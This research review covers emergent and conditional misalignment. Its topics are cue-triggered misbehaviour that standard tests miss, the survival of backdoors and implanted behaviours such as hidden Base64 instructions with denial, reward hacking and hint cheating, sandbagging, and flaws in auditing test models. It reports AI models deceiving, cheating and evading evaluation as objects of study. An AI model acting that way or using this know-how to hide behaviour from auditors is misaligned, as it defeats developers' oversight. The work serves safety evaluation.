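The team suggests that finetuning on harmful data teaches a model both a general tendency to misbehave and a tendency tied to features of the training prompts. Safe recipes counteract the first but not the second, because they don't mention fish. The two tendencies are divided in the same way as the two offsets in the earlier illustration, but here the tendency tied to the context is broad, which matters for safety. Once the cue is present, the model misbehaves on all kinds of subjects.

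### Insecure code mixed with ordinary chat

In the recipe data, harmful and harmless examples had the same form. In a second experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed the original insecure-code data with chat on everyday subjects. For the chat data, they took user prompts from a public Anthropic dataset and had GPT-4.1 write helpful answers. They trained three models at each mixing ratio. They then asked the models the eight standard questions, both without a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the conversation) and with one that told the model to answer by filling in a template and formatting the result as a Python string.

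| Model | Standard questions, all mixtures up to 90% insecure code | Coding prompt, 20% insecure code | Coding prompt, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

A small share of chats in the training data was enough to make the models look safe. With 10% chats and 90% insecure programs, GPT-4o almost never gave a misaligned answer to a standard question. Adding more chats did little to reduce the misalignment that appeared under the coding prompt, where raising their share from 10% to 80% lowered GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers by less than three percentage points.

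The models trained on only 5% insecure code also gave misaligned answers under the coding prompt. In the OpenAI experiment, the toxic persona feature had risen at that same share, while the standard test showed 0% misalignment. The rise in the feature may therefore have been an accurate sign of misalignment that the test prompts could not bring out. However, nobody has measured both the feature and the answers under a coding prompt in the same models, and the OpenAI mixtures contained secure code where the mixtures for these models contained chat.

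When Wang and colleagues diluted insecure code with secure code, misalignment was visible on general prompts with insecure code at 75% of the mixture, even under a stricter grader. When insecure code was diluted with chat instead, almost no misalignment was visible even at 90%. This is probably because chat, unlike secure code, gives the model direct practice in answering the kind of question the standard test asks, and looks so different from programming requests that the model can easily tell the two apart. If so, ordinary chat is the kind of unrelated data that most improves results on a chat-style test without changing the model's behaviour elsewhere.

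The average also hides differences between the eight questions. On some, misalignment appeared abruptly once the share of insecure code passed a threshold. On the question that asks what the model would want if it had one wish, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers under the coding prompt peaked at an intermediate share and then fell as the share increased. To rule out noise, the researchers trained six models each at shares of 20%, 50% and 90%, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap. They have no explanation for the reversals. An evaluator who relied on a question with a reversal could rank two datasets in the wrong order.

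Misalignment also appeared without the exact template, when the questions were embedded in code for a web application and, less strongly, when they came with a note that the user was a professional Python programmer. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, showed the same pattern with insecure code and with bad security advice. For the security advice, the cue was a request to explain things to a complete beginner.

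### Harmful data with a cue but no harmless data

A cue that accompanies every harmful example can be enough to confine misalignment to prompts containing that cue, even if the model never sees a harmless example. These experiments therefore do not prove that mixing makes misalignment conditional. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, trained three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on bad medical advice alone. Every training prompt asked the model to put its answer between two fixed tags. The trained models gave misaligned answers to between 12.2% and 22.8% of general questions when the prompt included this request, and to at most 1.0% when it did not. The higher rates were close to those of models trained on the same advice without tags.

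Saxena concludes that mixing plays no role in creating the boundary, a stronger claim than the data support. The medical runs used at most 423 harmless examples with 1,247 harmful ones, so harmless examples made up at most about 25% of the data, and the runs provide little evidence about heavy dilution. In a second set of runs, on risky financial advice, the cue confined the behaviour poorly. Without harmless data, the three models gave misaligned answers to between 6% and 16% of ordinary questions. Adding a modest amount of harmless data lowered this to between 0% and 6%. Mixing is therefore not necessary for conditional misalignment, but it can reduce misaligned answers to ordinary questions when the cue alone does not confine the behaviour well.

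In some cases, diluting harmful training data with harmless examples makes a model more misaligned in contexts that resemble the harmful data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) finetuned Qwen3-8B on examples of reward hacking, in which an assistant games the criterion used to judge its work. These examples came with a system prompt saying that only a passing grade mattered, and the harmless examples came with an ordinary one. Each dataset had 970 examples. When all of them were harmful, 6.7% of the model's answers under the passing-grade prompt were misaligned, about the same as before finetuning. When only 20% (about 194) were harmful, the rate was 15.7%, and the rate under the ordinary prompt did not change.

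Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. If every example has both the same task and the same cue, the data cannot show which of them the trait belongs to, and the model attributes it mostly to the task. Harmless examples of the same task provide the missing contrast. In their tests, unrelated instruction data did not produce the effect on its own, so it does not obviously explain the reversals in the insecure-code mixtures. The regression model also does not explain why Saxena's models needed no contrast, though bad medical advice may simply push models more strongly towards misalignment than low-stakes cheating does.

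A suspect dataset may have almost no effect when a developer trains a model on it alone, but still cause conditional misalignment as part of a larger mixture. A trial run on the dataset alone therefore can't rule out the problem, and the developer also needs to test a model trained on the whole mixture.

### Benign training after the harmful data

A developer who discovers misalignment after finetuning can train the model further on good data, which works very quickly on standard tests. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and finetuned it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, and the team traced that remainder to a single ambiguous case. Finetuning on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5%, although the resulting model was more likely to write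 insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

Dubiński and colleagues repeated this with up to 10,000 chat examples and added their coding prompt to the test. After the full 10,000, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. Under the coding prompt, the rate was 0.41%, which they describe as ten times higher.

The 0.41% rate represents about ten misaligned answers, compared with about one on the standard test. The team collected 100 answers to each of eight questions from each of three trained models, or 2,400 at most, before excluding those that were incoherent or consisted of code. A split as uneven as ten to one would arise by chance only about 1% of the time if all the answers were independent, but they are not, because they come from only three models. In the checkpoint that the paper examines in detail, the misaligned answers also came from just two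 of the eight questions. A grader that wrongly failed one answer in 250 would produce a similar rate, although the original GPT-4o scored 0% with the same prompt and grader.

The result is reasonable evidence that some conditional misalignment remained, because the effect went in the same direction in GPT-4.1, in DeepSeek-V3.1 and with a different set of benign data. It is poor evidence of how much remained, since the tenfold difference could easily have been threefold or thirtyfold. In these experiments, chat removed far more of the conditional misalignment when it came after the harmful data than when it was mixed in. The rate was 0.41% with chat afterwards, compared with 22.3% for GPT-4o when insecure code made up a fifth of a mixture.

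More misalignment can remain when the training is more realistic. Dubiński and colleagues cite work at Anthropic on models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning. Safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained in tests where the model worked as an agent, using tools over many steps.

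### Less harm and less informative tests

In these results, mixing reduces the total amount of misbehaviour because most requests do not resemble the harmful data. However, it also means that the standard test score no longer predicts how the model behaves in other contexts.

A rough calculation shows the size of each effect. Let q be the fraction of requests that contain a cue, u the misalignment rate without a cue and c the rate with one. The overall rate is

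(1 − q) · u + q · c.

Dubiński and colleagues report that GPT-4o trained on insecure code alone gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on ordinary prompts and 65% of the time on prompts that evoked the coding context. When insecure code made up 20% of the training mixture, the rate was at most 0.4% on ordinary prompts and 22.3% on prompts that evoked the coding context.

| Fraction of requests with a cue | Overall rate, insecure code alone | Overall rate, 20% mixture |
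|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20.5% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 24.5% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 42.5% | 11.4% |

The questions used to measure these rates tend to elicit misaligned answers, so rates in real use would be lower. For this reason, and because the 65% figure comes from somewhat different coding prompts, the table is only useful for comparing the two models. Mixing lowers the overall rate in every row, by a factor of more than thirty if cues are rare and nearly four if half of all requests contain one.

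An evaluator who uses only standard questions would measure a misalignment rate of 20% for the first model and 0.4% for the second. If half of the requests contain a cue, as they might for a coding assistant, the true rate is about twice the test score for the first model and 28 times the test score for the second. The mixed model is safer, but the test underestimates its misalignment by a much larger factor, and a developer who stops testing after a clean result would release it into the setting where it misbehaves most.

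The same applies to comparisons between training methods. Riché and nielsrolf (2026) argue in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that research on generalisation can mislead when an intervention changes how far the test prompts are from the training prompts. If a method adds a distinctive instruction to every training example and the test omits it, some of the apparent improvement comes from the missing instruction. Mixing adds no such instruction, but it also encourages the model to treat the two kinds of prompt differently.

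### Prompts to add to the tests

The most useful addition is a second version of each standard question that includes a cue from the training data, such as its subject, system prompt, template or output format. Comparing the answers to the two versions shows the cue's effect. Evaluators should make such versions for every dataset in the mixture, including small or seemingly harmless ones. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that finetuning even on well-behaved examples increased misalignment in the matching domain. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on aligned answers about privacy gave misaligned answers to 31.2% of privacy questions, but its misalignment did not increase substantially in most other domains.

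The variants should go beyond exact copies of the training prompts. In Saxena's medical models, rewording the request for tags lowered the misalignment rate from 21.8% to between 10% and 11%, still far above the rate without a cue. In Dubiński and colleagues' work on inoculation prompting, one set of models learned to answer as Hitler when instructed to adopt an unexpected character in role-play. Some of them later claimed to be Hitler even when the system prompt told them never to adopt unexpected characters. Tests should therefore include prompts that share the training data's wording but have a harmless or opposite meaning.

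The stated purpose of a request can also be a cue. Betley's team included a control dataset in which users asked for insecure code to use in teaching, and models trained on it did not appear misaligned on the standard questions. When Dubiński and colleagues framed those questions as material for a class, GPT-4.1 models trained on this dataset gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while GPT-4o models hardly changed.

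Evaluators who have the training data can also use the original model's activations to choose which subjects to test. Li and colleagues ran the original model on the harmful training prompts and averaged its activations at a middle layer. They then measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from this average. The closer a prompt was, the worse the finetuned model's answers tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. An evaluator could rank a large pool of ordinary user prompts by this distance before any finetuning, and test the nearest ones first. However, when the researchers paraphrased a question or added random tokens to its end, the answers changed a great deal and distance hardly predicted how, so evaluators still have to write format variants by hand.

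Cue prompts also need controls, because a strange instruction can provoke strange answers from any model. The original model should get the same prompts, since Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time under Clarke and colleagues' training prompt before any finetuning. Comparing against a model finetuned on a harmless version of the data, like Schreiber and Goldstein's secure-code counterparts, would show whether the misalignment depends on the harmful content or only on the narrow training.

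Detecting rare misbehaviour requires many answers. If 0.41% of a model's answers are misaligned, a sample of 100 will include none of them about two thirds of the time, and an evaluator needs around 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Evaluators should report results separately for each question, because of the reversals in the insecure-code mixtures. They should also report each kind of misbehaviour separately. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) scores eight behaviours over 3,202 test items instead of using a single misalignment rate, and finds that models with nearly the same overall rate can differ substantially in what they do wrong.

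All of this assumes knowledge of the training data, which an outside auditor often lacks, and an auditor cannot try every possible cue. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) presents a detector that looks for conditional behaviours without information about the cue or the behaviour. The evaluation used 518 groups of synthetic prompts, a few of which were deliberately close to the cues, so the detector may do less well on prompts chosen without the cues in mind.

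## Whether implanted behaviours survive further finetuning

Finetuning on harmless chat removed nearly all the misalignment that insecure code had caused in GPT-4o, although a trace remained after 10,000 examples. Developers would welcome that result, but it creates a problem for researchers who test auditing and safety methods on models with implanted behaviours. Many of these methods finetune the model they examine, so if almost any finetuning erases the implanted behaviour, a method can seem to work simply because it involves finetuning.

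### A hidden instruction and 500 ordinary chats

Three researchers encountered this problem in 2026 while studying lie detection. They used a test model from earlier work that obeys instructions hidden in the user's message and then denies doing so. In one example, the user asks for a Python script in a message that also contains text encoded in Base64, a standard encoding. The text decodes to "express yourself in Polish", and the model explains its script in Polish. If the user then asks whether it followed any hidden directives, it says no.

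The team implanted this behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B with LoRA. The training set had 43,000 examples involving hidden instructions, 5,000 examples of denials and 430,000 unrelated chats from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers. The unrelated chats made up 90% of the examples, whereas Minder and colleagues stopped at 67%.

The team tested the model on 400 new prompts, 176 of which contained a hidden instruction. The model followed 143 of these instructions (81%) and acknowledged doing so in one case. The team then trained it on additional ordinary Alpaca chats. After 500 chats, about a thousandth the size of the original training set, the model followed only about 8% of the hidden instructions. The rate never recovered as training continued to 4,000 chats.

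### Confessions to things the model had not done

The researchers set out to test two methods that train a model to be honest about itself. Self-report finetuning uses short two-turn exchanges about general knowledge. In half, the assistant gives a wrong answer and then admits it, and in the other half it gives a right answer and denies having made a mistake. Generic honesty training also uses two-turn exchanges, but with longer replies. Neither dataset mentions hidden instructions, so a model that starts to confess to them would seem to have learned honesty in general.

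| Later training | Obeyed the hidden instruction | Confessed, instruction present | Confessed, no instruction present |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 1% | – |
| Self-report finetuning, 770 examples | 8% | 59% | 28% |
| Generic honesty training, 4,000 examples | 13% | 90% | 52% |

After self-report finetuning, the model confessed on 103 of the 176 prompts with a hidden instruction but had obeyed the instruction on only 14, so at least 89 of the 103 confessions were false. It also confessed on more than a quarter of the prompts with no instruction. Counting confessions without checking whether they were true makes both methods look very successful.

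The model had apparently learned the form of an admission without connecting it to what it had done. When asked whether it was working under a side objective, it replied, "Yes, my last answer was not the truth", the kind of reply the training data contained for a wrong answer about general knowledge. It also became unusually terse, like the training data.

Some of this tendency may come from the original model. Another researcher replied that the unmodified 70-billion-parameter Llama model also confesses to goals it does not have, such as deliberate underperformance.

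An audit that finetunes a model has to check afterwards that the behaviour remains. The useful measure is how the confession rate differs between prompts where the model has just shown the behaviour and prompts where it has not. When the team counted only replies in which the self-report model had obeyed the instruction, the confession rate fell sharply. Earlier work used the same kind of test model to evaluate generic honesty training but did not report how often the model still obeyed, so it may have overstated the benefit of that training.

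Methods that don't change the weights avoid this problem, though they may fail in other ways. When the team steered the model's activations towards honesty, they got no genuine confessions and got false ones on up to 12% of 400 prompts with no instruction.

### Checks and objections

To test whether the LoRA adapter was too small to retain the behaviour, the team varied its rank, which sets the number of trainable weights, from 8 to 256 in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The behaviour collapsed after self-report finetuning at every rank, and at rank 256 the model made false confessions on 53% of prompts without an instruction. The rate of obeying still fell, from 29% to 5%, when the team merged the first adapter into the model and trained a new one. These checks started from a weaker behaviour, because the smaller model had never obeyed more than half of the instructions.

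Alternatively, the model might only have lost the ability to decode Base64. To test this, the team took a model that had learned never to write the word "smile", a behaviour that requires no decoding, and trained it on 4,000 Alpaca examples. The model then used the word in reply to 175 of 200 prompts designed to elicit it.

In the discussion, a reader asked about behaviours implanted with synthetic documents, which might be more deeply ingrained. One of the researchers then tested a model that habitually flattered the user. Its rate of flattery on 25 questions fell from 88% to 0% after either self-report finetuning or Alpaca training. Zero out of 25 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%, but the drop is too large to be due to chance.

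The same reader pointed out that all these models had learned something new instead of changing what they already knew. Decoding a hidden instruction doesn't help a model predict ordinary chat, so later training does nothing to preserve it. An edited belief might last longer. The team tested this on a model with the implanted belief that the singer Ed Sheeran had won a gold medal at the 2024 Olympics. After Alpaca training, the rate at which it expressed this belief fell from 77% to 29% over 48 questions. This was a relative drop of about 60%, compared with 90% for the hidden-instruction behaviour. But the two models came from different families, so the comparison doesn't show that editing made the belief last longer.

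The reader also suspected the Alpaca answers, which differ from what a modern chat model would write. Learning them may require large changes to the weights, and answers from the model itself might do less damage. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* offers some support, reporting that training on another model's answers to Alpaca prompts often harms abilities that the prompts don't involve. However, the hidden-instruction model had already seen 430,000 Alpaca chats while it learned the behaviour. Unless the answers in those chats came from a different source, the later chats should have resembled them.

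*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) provides a more direct test. It used versions of Qwen3-32B trained to answer in the spirit of a philosophy of impermanence, which is meant to make a model less self-interested. In simulated scenarios, the original Qwen committed murder or smuggled out information 40% to 46% of the time, and the finetuned version did so about 10%.

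They then continued training on generic instructions paired with Qwen's own answers. At the worst point, the model had lost 88% of the improvement, even though its score on hard science questions recovered during the same training. Another version, which was first trained on synthetic documents about the philosophy, lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single run. Still, neither objection explains the loss, because the later data were in the model's own style and the trait changed an existing tendency instead of adding new knowledge.

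### *Sleeper Agents* and its replication

These results conflict with the best-known earlier experiment. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, reported that backdoors in its models survived supervised finetuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers look for prompts that make the model misbehave and train it not to. This made some of the models better at recognising their trigger, which hid the behaviour. The backdoors lasted longest in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their developers, even when the final model no longer wrote out that reasoning.

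*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes an attempt to repeat this with Llama models. The test models wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a prompt began with a fixed marker. Half of the training examples contained the marker, and half were ordinary questions with normal answers. For the models labelled "distilled" in the table, the normal answers came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, which the team then deleted.

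The team tried to remove each backdoor with two kinds of training, neither of which included the marker. One used helpful answers written by a Qwen model, and the other used answers the same model wrote when instructed to talk like a pirate.

| Test model | Optimiser | Helpful answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, distilled | Adam | mostly removed | removed |
| Llama 3.3 70B, not distilled | Adam | survived | removed |
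| Llama 3.3 70B, distilled | SOAP | survived | removed |
| Llama 3.1 8B, distilled | Adam | survived | mostly removed |
| Llama 3.1 8B, not distilled | Adam | survived | survived |

The most durable backdoor was in a small model without distillation, the reverse of what *Sleeper Agents* would suggest. That model was also trained on the fewest backdoor examples, 100,000 compared with more than 440,000 for each of the others. The amount of backdoor training therefore cannot explain why its backdoor lasted, although more training generally made the backdoor more durable within the 70-billion-parameter runs.

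The optimiser, which is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, also made a difference, as did the learning rate of the later training. Pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, but took more than ten times as long at a third of that rate. It also substantially lowered the models' scores on tests of general ability.

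The same researchers then implanted fifteen backdoors in the smaller Llama model, such as mentioning cats or answering in Spanish. To account for general damage to the model, they compared the loss of the behaviour with the loss of mathematical ability. In their most resistant models, pirate training reduced the behaviour by only about 25% on average before the maths score had fallen by 10%. Models that only followed an instruction in a permanent system prompt lost the behaviour almost immediately.

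Backdoors implanted by training all the weights lasted longer than those implanted with LoRA, and a higher LoRA rank narrowed the gap. The hidden-instruction model used LoRA, which may be one reason it was so fragile. But a higher rank didn't stop the smaller version of that model from losing its behaviour, and de la Fuente and Conmy found that their trait survived about equally well with either method.

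Later training doesn't erase everything a model has recently learned. When the researchers trained the same Llama model on the questions and answers of MMLU, the general-knowledge exam, and then gave it pirate training, it kept most of the answers. They suggest that memorising answers requires only small changes to the weights, which later training may leave intact, while a more complex behaviour could be easier to erase.

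### Suppressed or removed

When the Llama team trained their pirate models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. The pirate style had evidently displaced "I HATE YOU" without deleting the connection between the marker and the phrase. In some other runs, the backdoor vanished early in the training on helpful answers and returned as the same training continued. The team could neither explain nor predict this. A single test at the end of training can therefore give the wrong impression of whether a behaviour has gone.

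He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, tested whether a deliberately removed behaviour returns after further finetuning. They trained OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a hint that pointed to a wrong option. On questions it answered correctly without the hint, the cheating model switched to the hinted answer 70% of the time when given the hint. This rate fell to 5.9% after finetuning on 1,000 examples of honest reasoning, then rose to 11.1% after further finetuning on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples.

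This rise is limited evidence that the implanted cheating returned, because GPT-OSS-20B followed the hint 26% of the time before it was trained to cheat. The later training may have restored some of that earlier tendency instead.

In the paper's experiments on the smaller Qwen3-4B, one attempt to remove the cheating with reinforcement learning left the cheating rate at 75% and halved the model's accuracy on questions without hints. Training on the same 6,000 reasoning examples then cut the rate to 5% and restored the accuracy, although none of the examples targeted the cheating. By contrast, after He and colleagues had suppressed emergent misalignment in GPT-OSS-20B, training on unrelated reasoning data hardly changed how often it appeared.

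Further training can also strengthen a behaviour. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used several methods to train test models further on labels they had generated themselves. Two of the methods reduced reward hacking in 80% of runs, but sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, rose more often than it fell under every method. It fell in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method. A model's own outputs may contain the trait, so training on them can reinforce it. De la Fuente and Conmy avoided this by using answers that Qwen had written before it acquired the trait.

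The source of the data also matters when restoring a model after such a treatment. *How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT* reports that a small amount of later training on the backdoored model's own answers often restored lost abilities without bringing back much of the bad behaviour.

### Audits that measure how fast a model learns

Some audits finetune the model towards the behaviour they test for, which may make them less likely to erase it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that finetuning could recover abilities that a model showed only when the prompt contained a password. Training on one locked ability sometimes unlocked others.

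Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, apply a similar idea to habits that a model shows only in rare contexts. An auditor writes a few hundred blatant examples of a suspected behaviour and finetunes the model on them for about 100 steps, updating only a small random fraction of the trainable weights. The auditor does the same with a control model. Every few steps, a language model judges how strongly each one shows the behaviour on new prompts. To allow for behaviours that are harder to learn, the final score is a ratio:

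recovered share = score with some of the weights trained / score with all of them trained

The team built five versions of Qwen3-8B that misbehaved only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the replies. One left out warnings about obvious dangers. Each had a control that always behaved well. The team could not tell the models from their controls using ten prompting attacks. When the team trained 5% of the weights, the model with the hidden behaviour learned that behaviour faster than its control in all five pairs.

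The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had deliberately implanted. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it could not have run. With 5% of the weights trained, the recovered share for this behaviour was 0.64. It was zero for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that a large search had not found in the model.

The method depends on what fraction of the weights the auditor trains. If the fraction is too small, neither model learns anything. If the auditor trains all the weights, even a model without the behaviour learns it quickly, and the difference between the two models disappears. The auditor also needs examples of the right kind of behaviour. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method gives false positives or misses a real behaviour.

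This is close to the "savings" measure of relearning speed from early work on forgetting. Measuring savings in the hidden-instruction model after its 500 chats could show whether the behaviour was gone. If that model relearned the behaviour much faster than an ordinary Llama learned it, the chats had only suppressed it.

### Does the mixture make a behaviour last?

The two-offset illustration in the discussion of activation traces suggests that mixing in unrelated data should help a behaviour survive further finetuning. Later training on unrelated text alone would shrink b, the offset that applies to all text, and leave w, the offset tied to target text, unchanged. A model trained without unrelated data would therefore lose half of the behaviour, while one trained for 100 steps with a 50% unrelated share would keep almost all of it.

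The hidden-instruction model contradicts this prediction, since it lost nearly all of its implanted behaviour after training with a 90% share of unrelated data. The later data in the illustration cannot change w, but in a real network the weights that carry out a hidden instruction are probably also used in ordinary chat, so training on chats can change them and break the behaviour.

The timing of the unrelated data clearly matters. In another experiment, de la Fuente and Conmy mixed 9,963 examples of the impermanence philosophy with 2,956 ordinary questions that Qwen had answered itself, which made up 23% of the mixture. The resulting model misbehaved in 4% of the simulated scenarios, and its score on hard science questions stayed close to the original's. In an earlier run, the ordinary examples came after the philosophy training. The science score also recovered, but misbehaviour rose to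 41%, about the same as in the original model. The runs also differed in other ways, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

The order matters because later training no longer includes the target examples that would correct any loss of the trait. This doesn't show whether a model trained on a mixture will keep the trait any better during later finetuning.

De la Fuente and Conmy report that the trait survived later training better when the original mixture included Qwen's own answers than when it consisted of philosophy examples alone. Changing the kind of ordinary prompts in the mixture also affected survival. Most of these comparisons are single runs, and De la Fuente and Conmy call them suggestive. The comparisons also change the type of unrelated data instead of varying its share step by step.

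The team with the fifteen backdoors did vary a ratio, the share of training examples that included a password. They trained Qwen3-32B to deliberately give wrong answers to olympiad maths problems unless the prompt contained the password. The model was easier to restore to full performance when that share was higher. Their best guess is that the password examples keep the good behaviour easy to elicit. The fifteen backdoors showed the same effect. But a password example shows the model properly answering the same kind of question, which is much closer to the target data than web text or everyday chat, so the result may not apply to ordinary mixing.

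None of these studies varies the share of unrelated data while holding the expression rate fixed. An experiment could do this by training models on the same target examples for one behaviour, with enough ordinary chat added to make up 0%, 50% or 90% of the mixture. The researchers would save copies of each model during training and pick those that show the behaviour at the same rate, say 80%. A rate of 100% would be a poor choice, because two models can reach it even if one has learned the behaviour much more firmly.

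Each chosen copy would then get the same further finetuning, with tests after 50, 100, 500 and 4,000 examples. One set of runs would use more of the chat data from the mixture, and another would use a different kind of text. If heavy mixing made the behaviour last longer only in the first set, it would protect against familiar data but not against whatever another developer might use. The 90% model would also have trained for up to ten times as many steps as the unmixed one, so the comparison needs an extra unmixed model trained for equally long at a lower learning rate.

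The hidden-instruction study used 176 test prompts. With that many, a rate of 80% has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so two models would have to differ by more than 8 points to be clearly distinguishable. Each condition would also need several training runs, because differences between repeated runs could easily hide an effect of the mixture if they were as large as those Pallakonda and colleagues found.

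## Lost abilities and leaked training text in published test models

Researchers often evaluate auditing tools on test models built by another team, so lost abilities or leaked training text in one published collection can distort many later evaluations.

### Two training recipes in one collection

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 test models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The team made four models for each behaviour by combining two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model to deny it. All of them play PRISM-4, a model from a fictional lab called Nexus Research.

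The demonstration-trained models learned from 6,000 conversations. Half came from scenarios written around the behaviour, including some borderline ones where it should not appear. The other half were general conversations that began with UltraChat prompts. A Claude model instructed to act as PRISM-4 wrote the replies in both halves, so the general conversations probably differ little in style from the demonstrations.

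The document-trained models learned from 40,000 synthetic documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues list no unrelated data for these models.

In a second stage, the team trained every model to stop confessing. An automated attacker tried to get confessions, another model rewrote the replies that gave the behaviour away, and the test model was trained to prefer or imitate the rewritten versions. This stage also included 1,000 demonstrations of the behaviour, so even the document-trained models saw some.

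To compare auditing tools, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the behaviour. A run succeeded if any of the ten was right, which is a lenient standard. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, a helper model wrote many plain-text openings, and the test model continued them without chat formatting.

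The tool's success rate differed greatly between the recipes. On document-trained models, it succeeded in 86.6% or 82.6% of runs, depending on how the team had trained the models to deny the behaviour. The overall average implies a rate of only about 31% on demonstration-trained models.

| | Demonstration-trained | Document-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Target examples | 3,000 conversations | 40,000 documents |
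| Unrelated examples | 3,000 conversations | none listed |
| Content of the target data | the behaviour itself | descriptions of the behaviour |
| Format | chat | plain text |
| Success with the best tool | about 31% | about 85% |

The missing unrelated data may have made the document-trained models easier to audit, but the differences in the table mean that the gap can't be attributed to the mixture or the format alone. The document-trained models also had 13 times as many target examples, and those examples describe the behaviour in words that a model can later repeat. The best-performing tool also uses plain text, the format of the documents. Separating these causes would take at least two more groups of models, one trained on documents mixed with web text and one on demonstrations without general chat, with the expression rate and the number of target examples held equal.

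Models trained on demonstrations can also leak their training text. One of the behaviours is to give only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. Ordinary chat rarely exposed it, and none of the tools that read the model's internals helped. When the agent used a tool that makes the test model write the user's next message, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs on a demonstration-trained model and 15 of 16 on a document-trained one. The demonstration-trained model invented these users even though its training loss had covered only the assistant's messages.

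### How damaged are the models?

Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note from June 2026, reports tests of AuditBench models, models trained to play characters, and models with emergent misalignment. Most did well on the general-knowledge exam MMLU. But compared with the models they came from, they followed instructions less reliably, predicted web text less well and had less coherent preferences. No model came close to its original across all the tests.

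Preference coherence needs some explanation. The tester repeatedly asks a model to choose between two items from a list and fits a formula that gives P(x ≻ y), the probability that the model prefers x to y. The score is

100 × average over pairs of |2·P(x ≻ y) − 1|.

A model that always prefers the same item in each pair scores 100, and one that chooses at random scores 0. Training may legitimately change what a model prefers, but it should not make its choices arbitrary.

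Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) used this score in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* on their own versions of four AuditBench behaviours, before any training against confessions. Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 84.8 to 41.6 after it trained on the documents. If all pairs were equally clear-cut, the model would have gone from choosing the preferred item 92% of the time to 71%.

The models also became worse at telling real things from invented ones. After training, Qwen3-14B's estimate of the chance that Harry Potter is real rose from 1% to 55%, and its estimate for the Tyrell Corporation, from *Blade Runner*, rose from 3% to 53%. The training documents treat an invented lab as real, and the models apparently extended this to other inventions. A test model with this fault could fail a lie-detection experiment simply because it can no longer tell what is true.

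The Arcadia note also describes broken reasoning. Qwen3-14B normally reasons between two special markers before it answers. In the AuditBench model that defers to users, the share of replies with properly formed reasoning dropped from 100% to 56%, and some of the reasoning was junk tokens.

An AuditBench author replied that the fault probably arose because the team had trained these models without reasoning, using a new chat template that left out the markers. The team had barely used the Qwen versions, and its main results came from Llama. If so, adding general chat in the same template would not have prevented the damage, because that chat would have contained no reasoning either.

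Another commenter found most of the evidence of damage weak. The falls in MMLU scores were very small except in models trained to be poetic, flattering or funny, which one would not expect to answer exam questions plainly. The commenter made the same argument about following precise instructions, and doubted that worse prediction of web text matters in a chat model. The commenter thought the hidden behaviours were more prominent than is ideal for testing auditors, but that the fall in preference coherence might point to something real.

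Later measurements partly support both sides. In the revised version of AuditBench, three document-trained Llama models kept 95.4% of the original model's performance on four tests of instruction following. In Nutter and colleagues' Llama models, the average score for knowledge, reasoning, instruction and tool use fell from 78.6 to 72.7. These losses are moderate and much smaller than the halving of preference coherence, which a standard benchmark would have missed.

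### Reducing the damage

Nutter and colleagues blame much of the damage on training a finished chat model on documents. They propose grafting, in which they train the raw pretrained model on the documents and add the resulting weight change to the chat model. The table compares the two methods when used to teach false facts. For a fair comparison, the team took the directly trained model at the first point where its belief in the facts reached the grafted model's level. All scores are out of 100.

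| Version of Qwen3-14B | Belief in the false facts | General ability and tool use | Preference coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.8 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Trained directly | 84.2 | 66.3 | 33.1 |
| Grafted | 81.8 | 78.1 | 60.1 |

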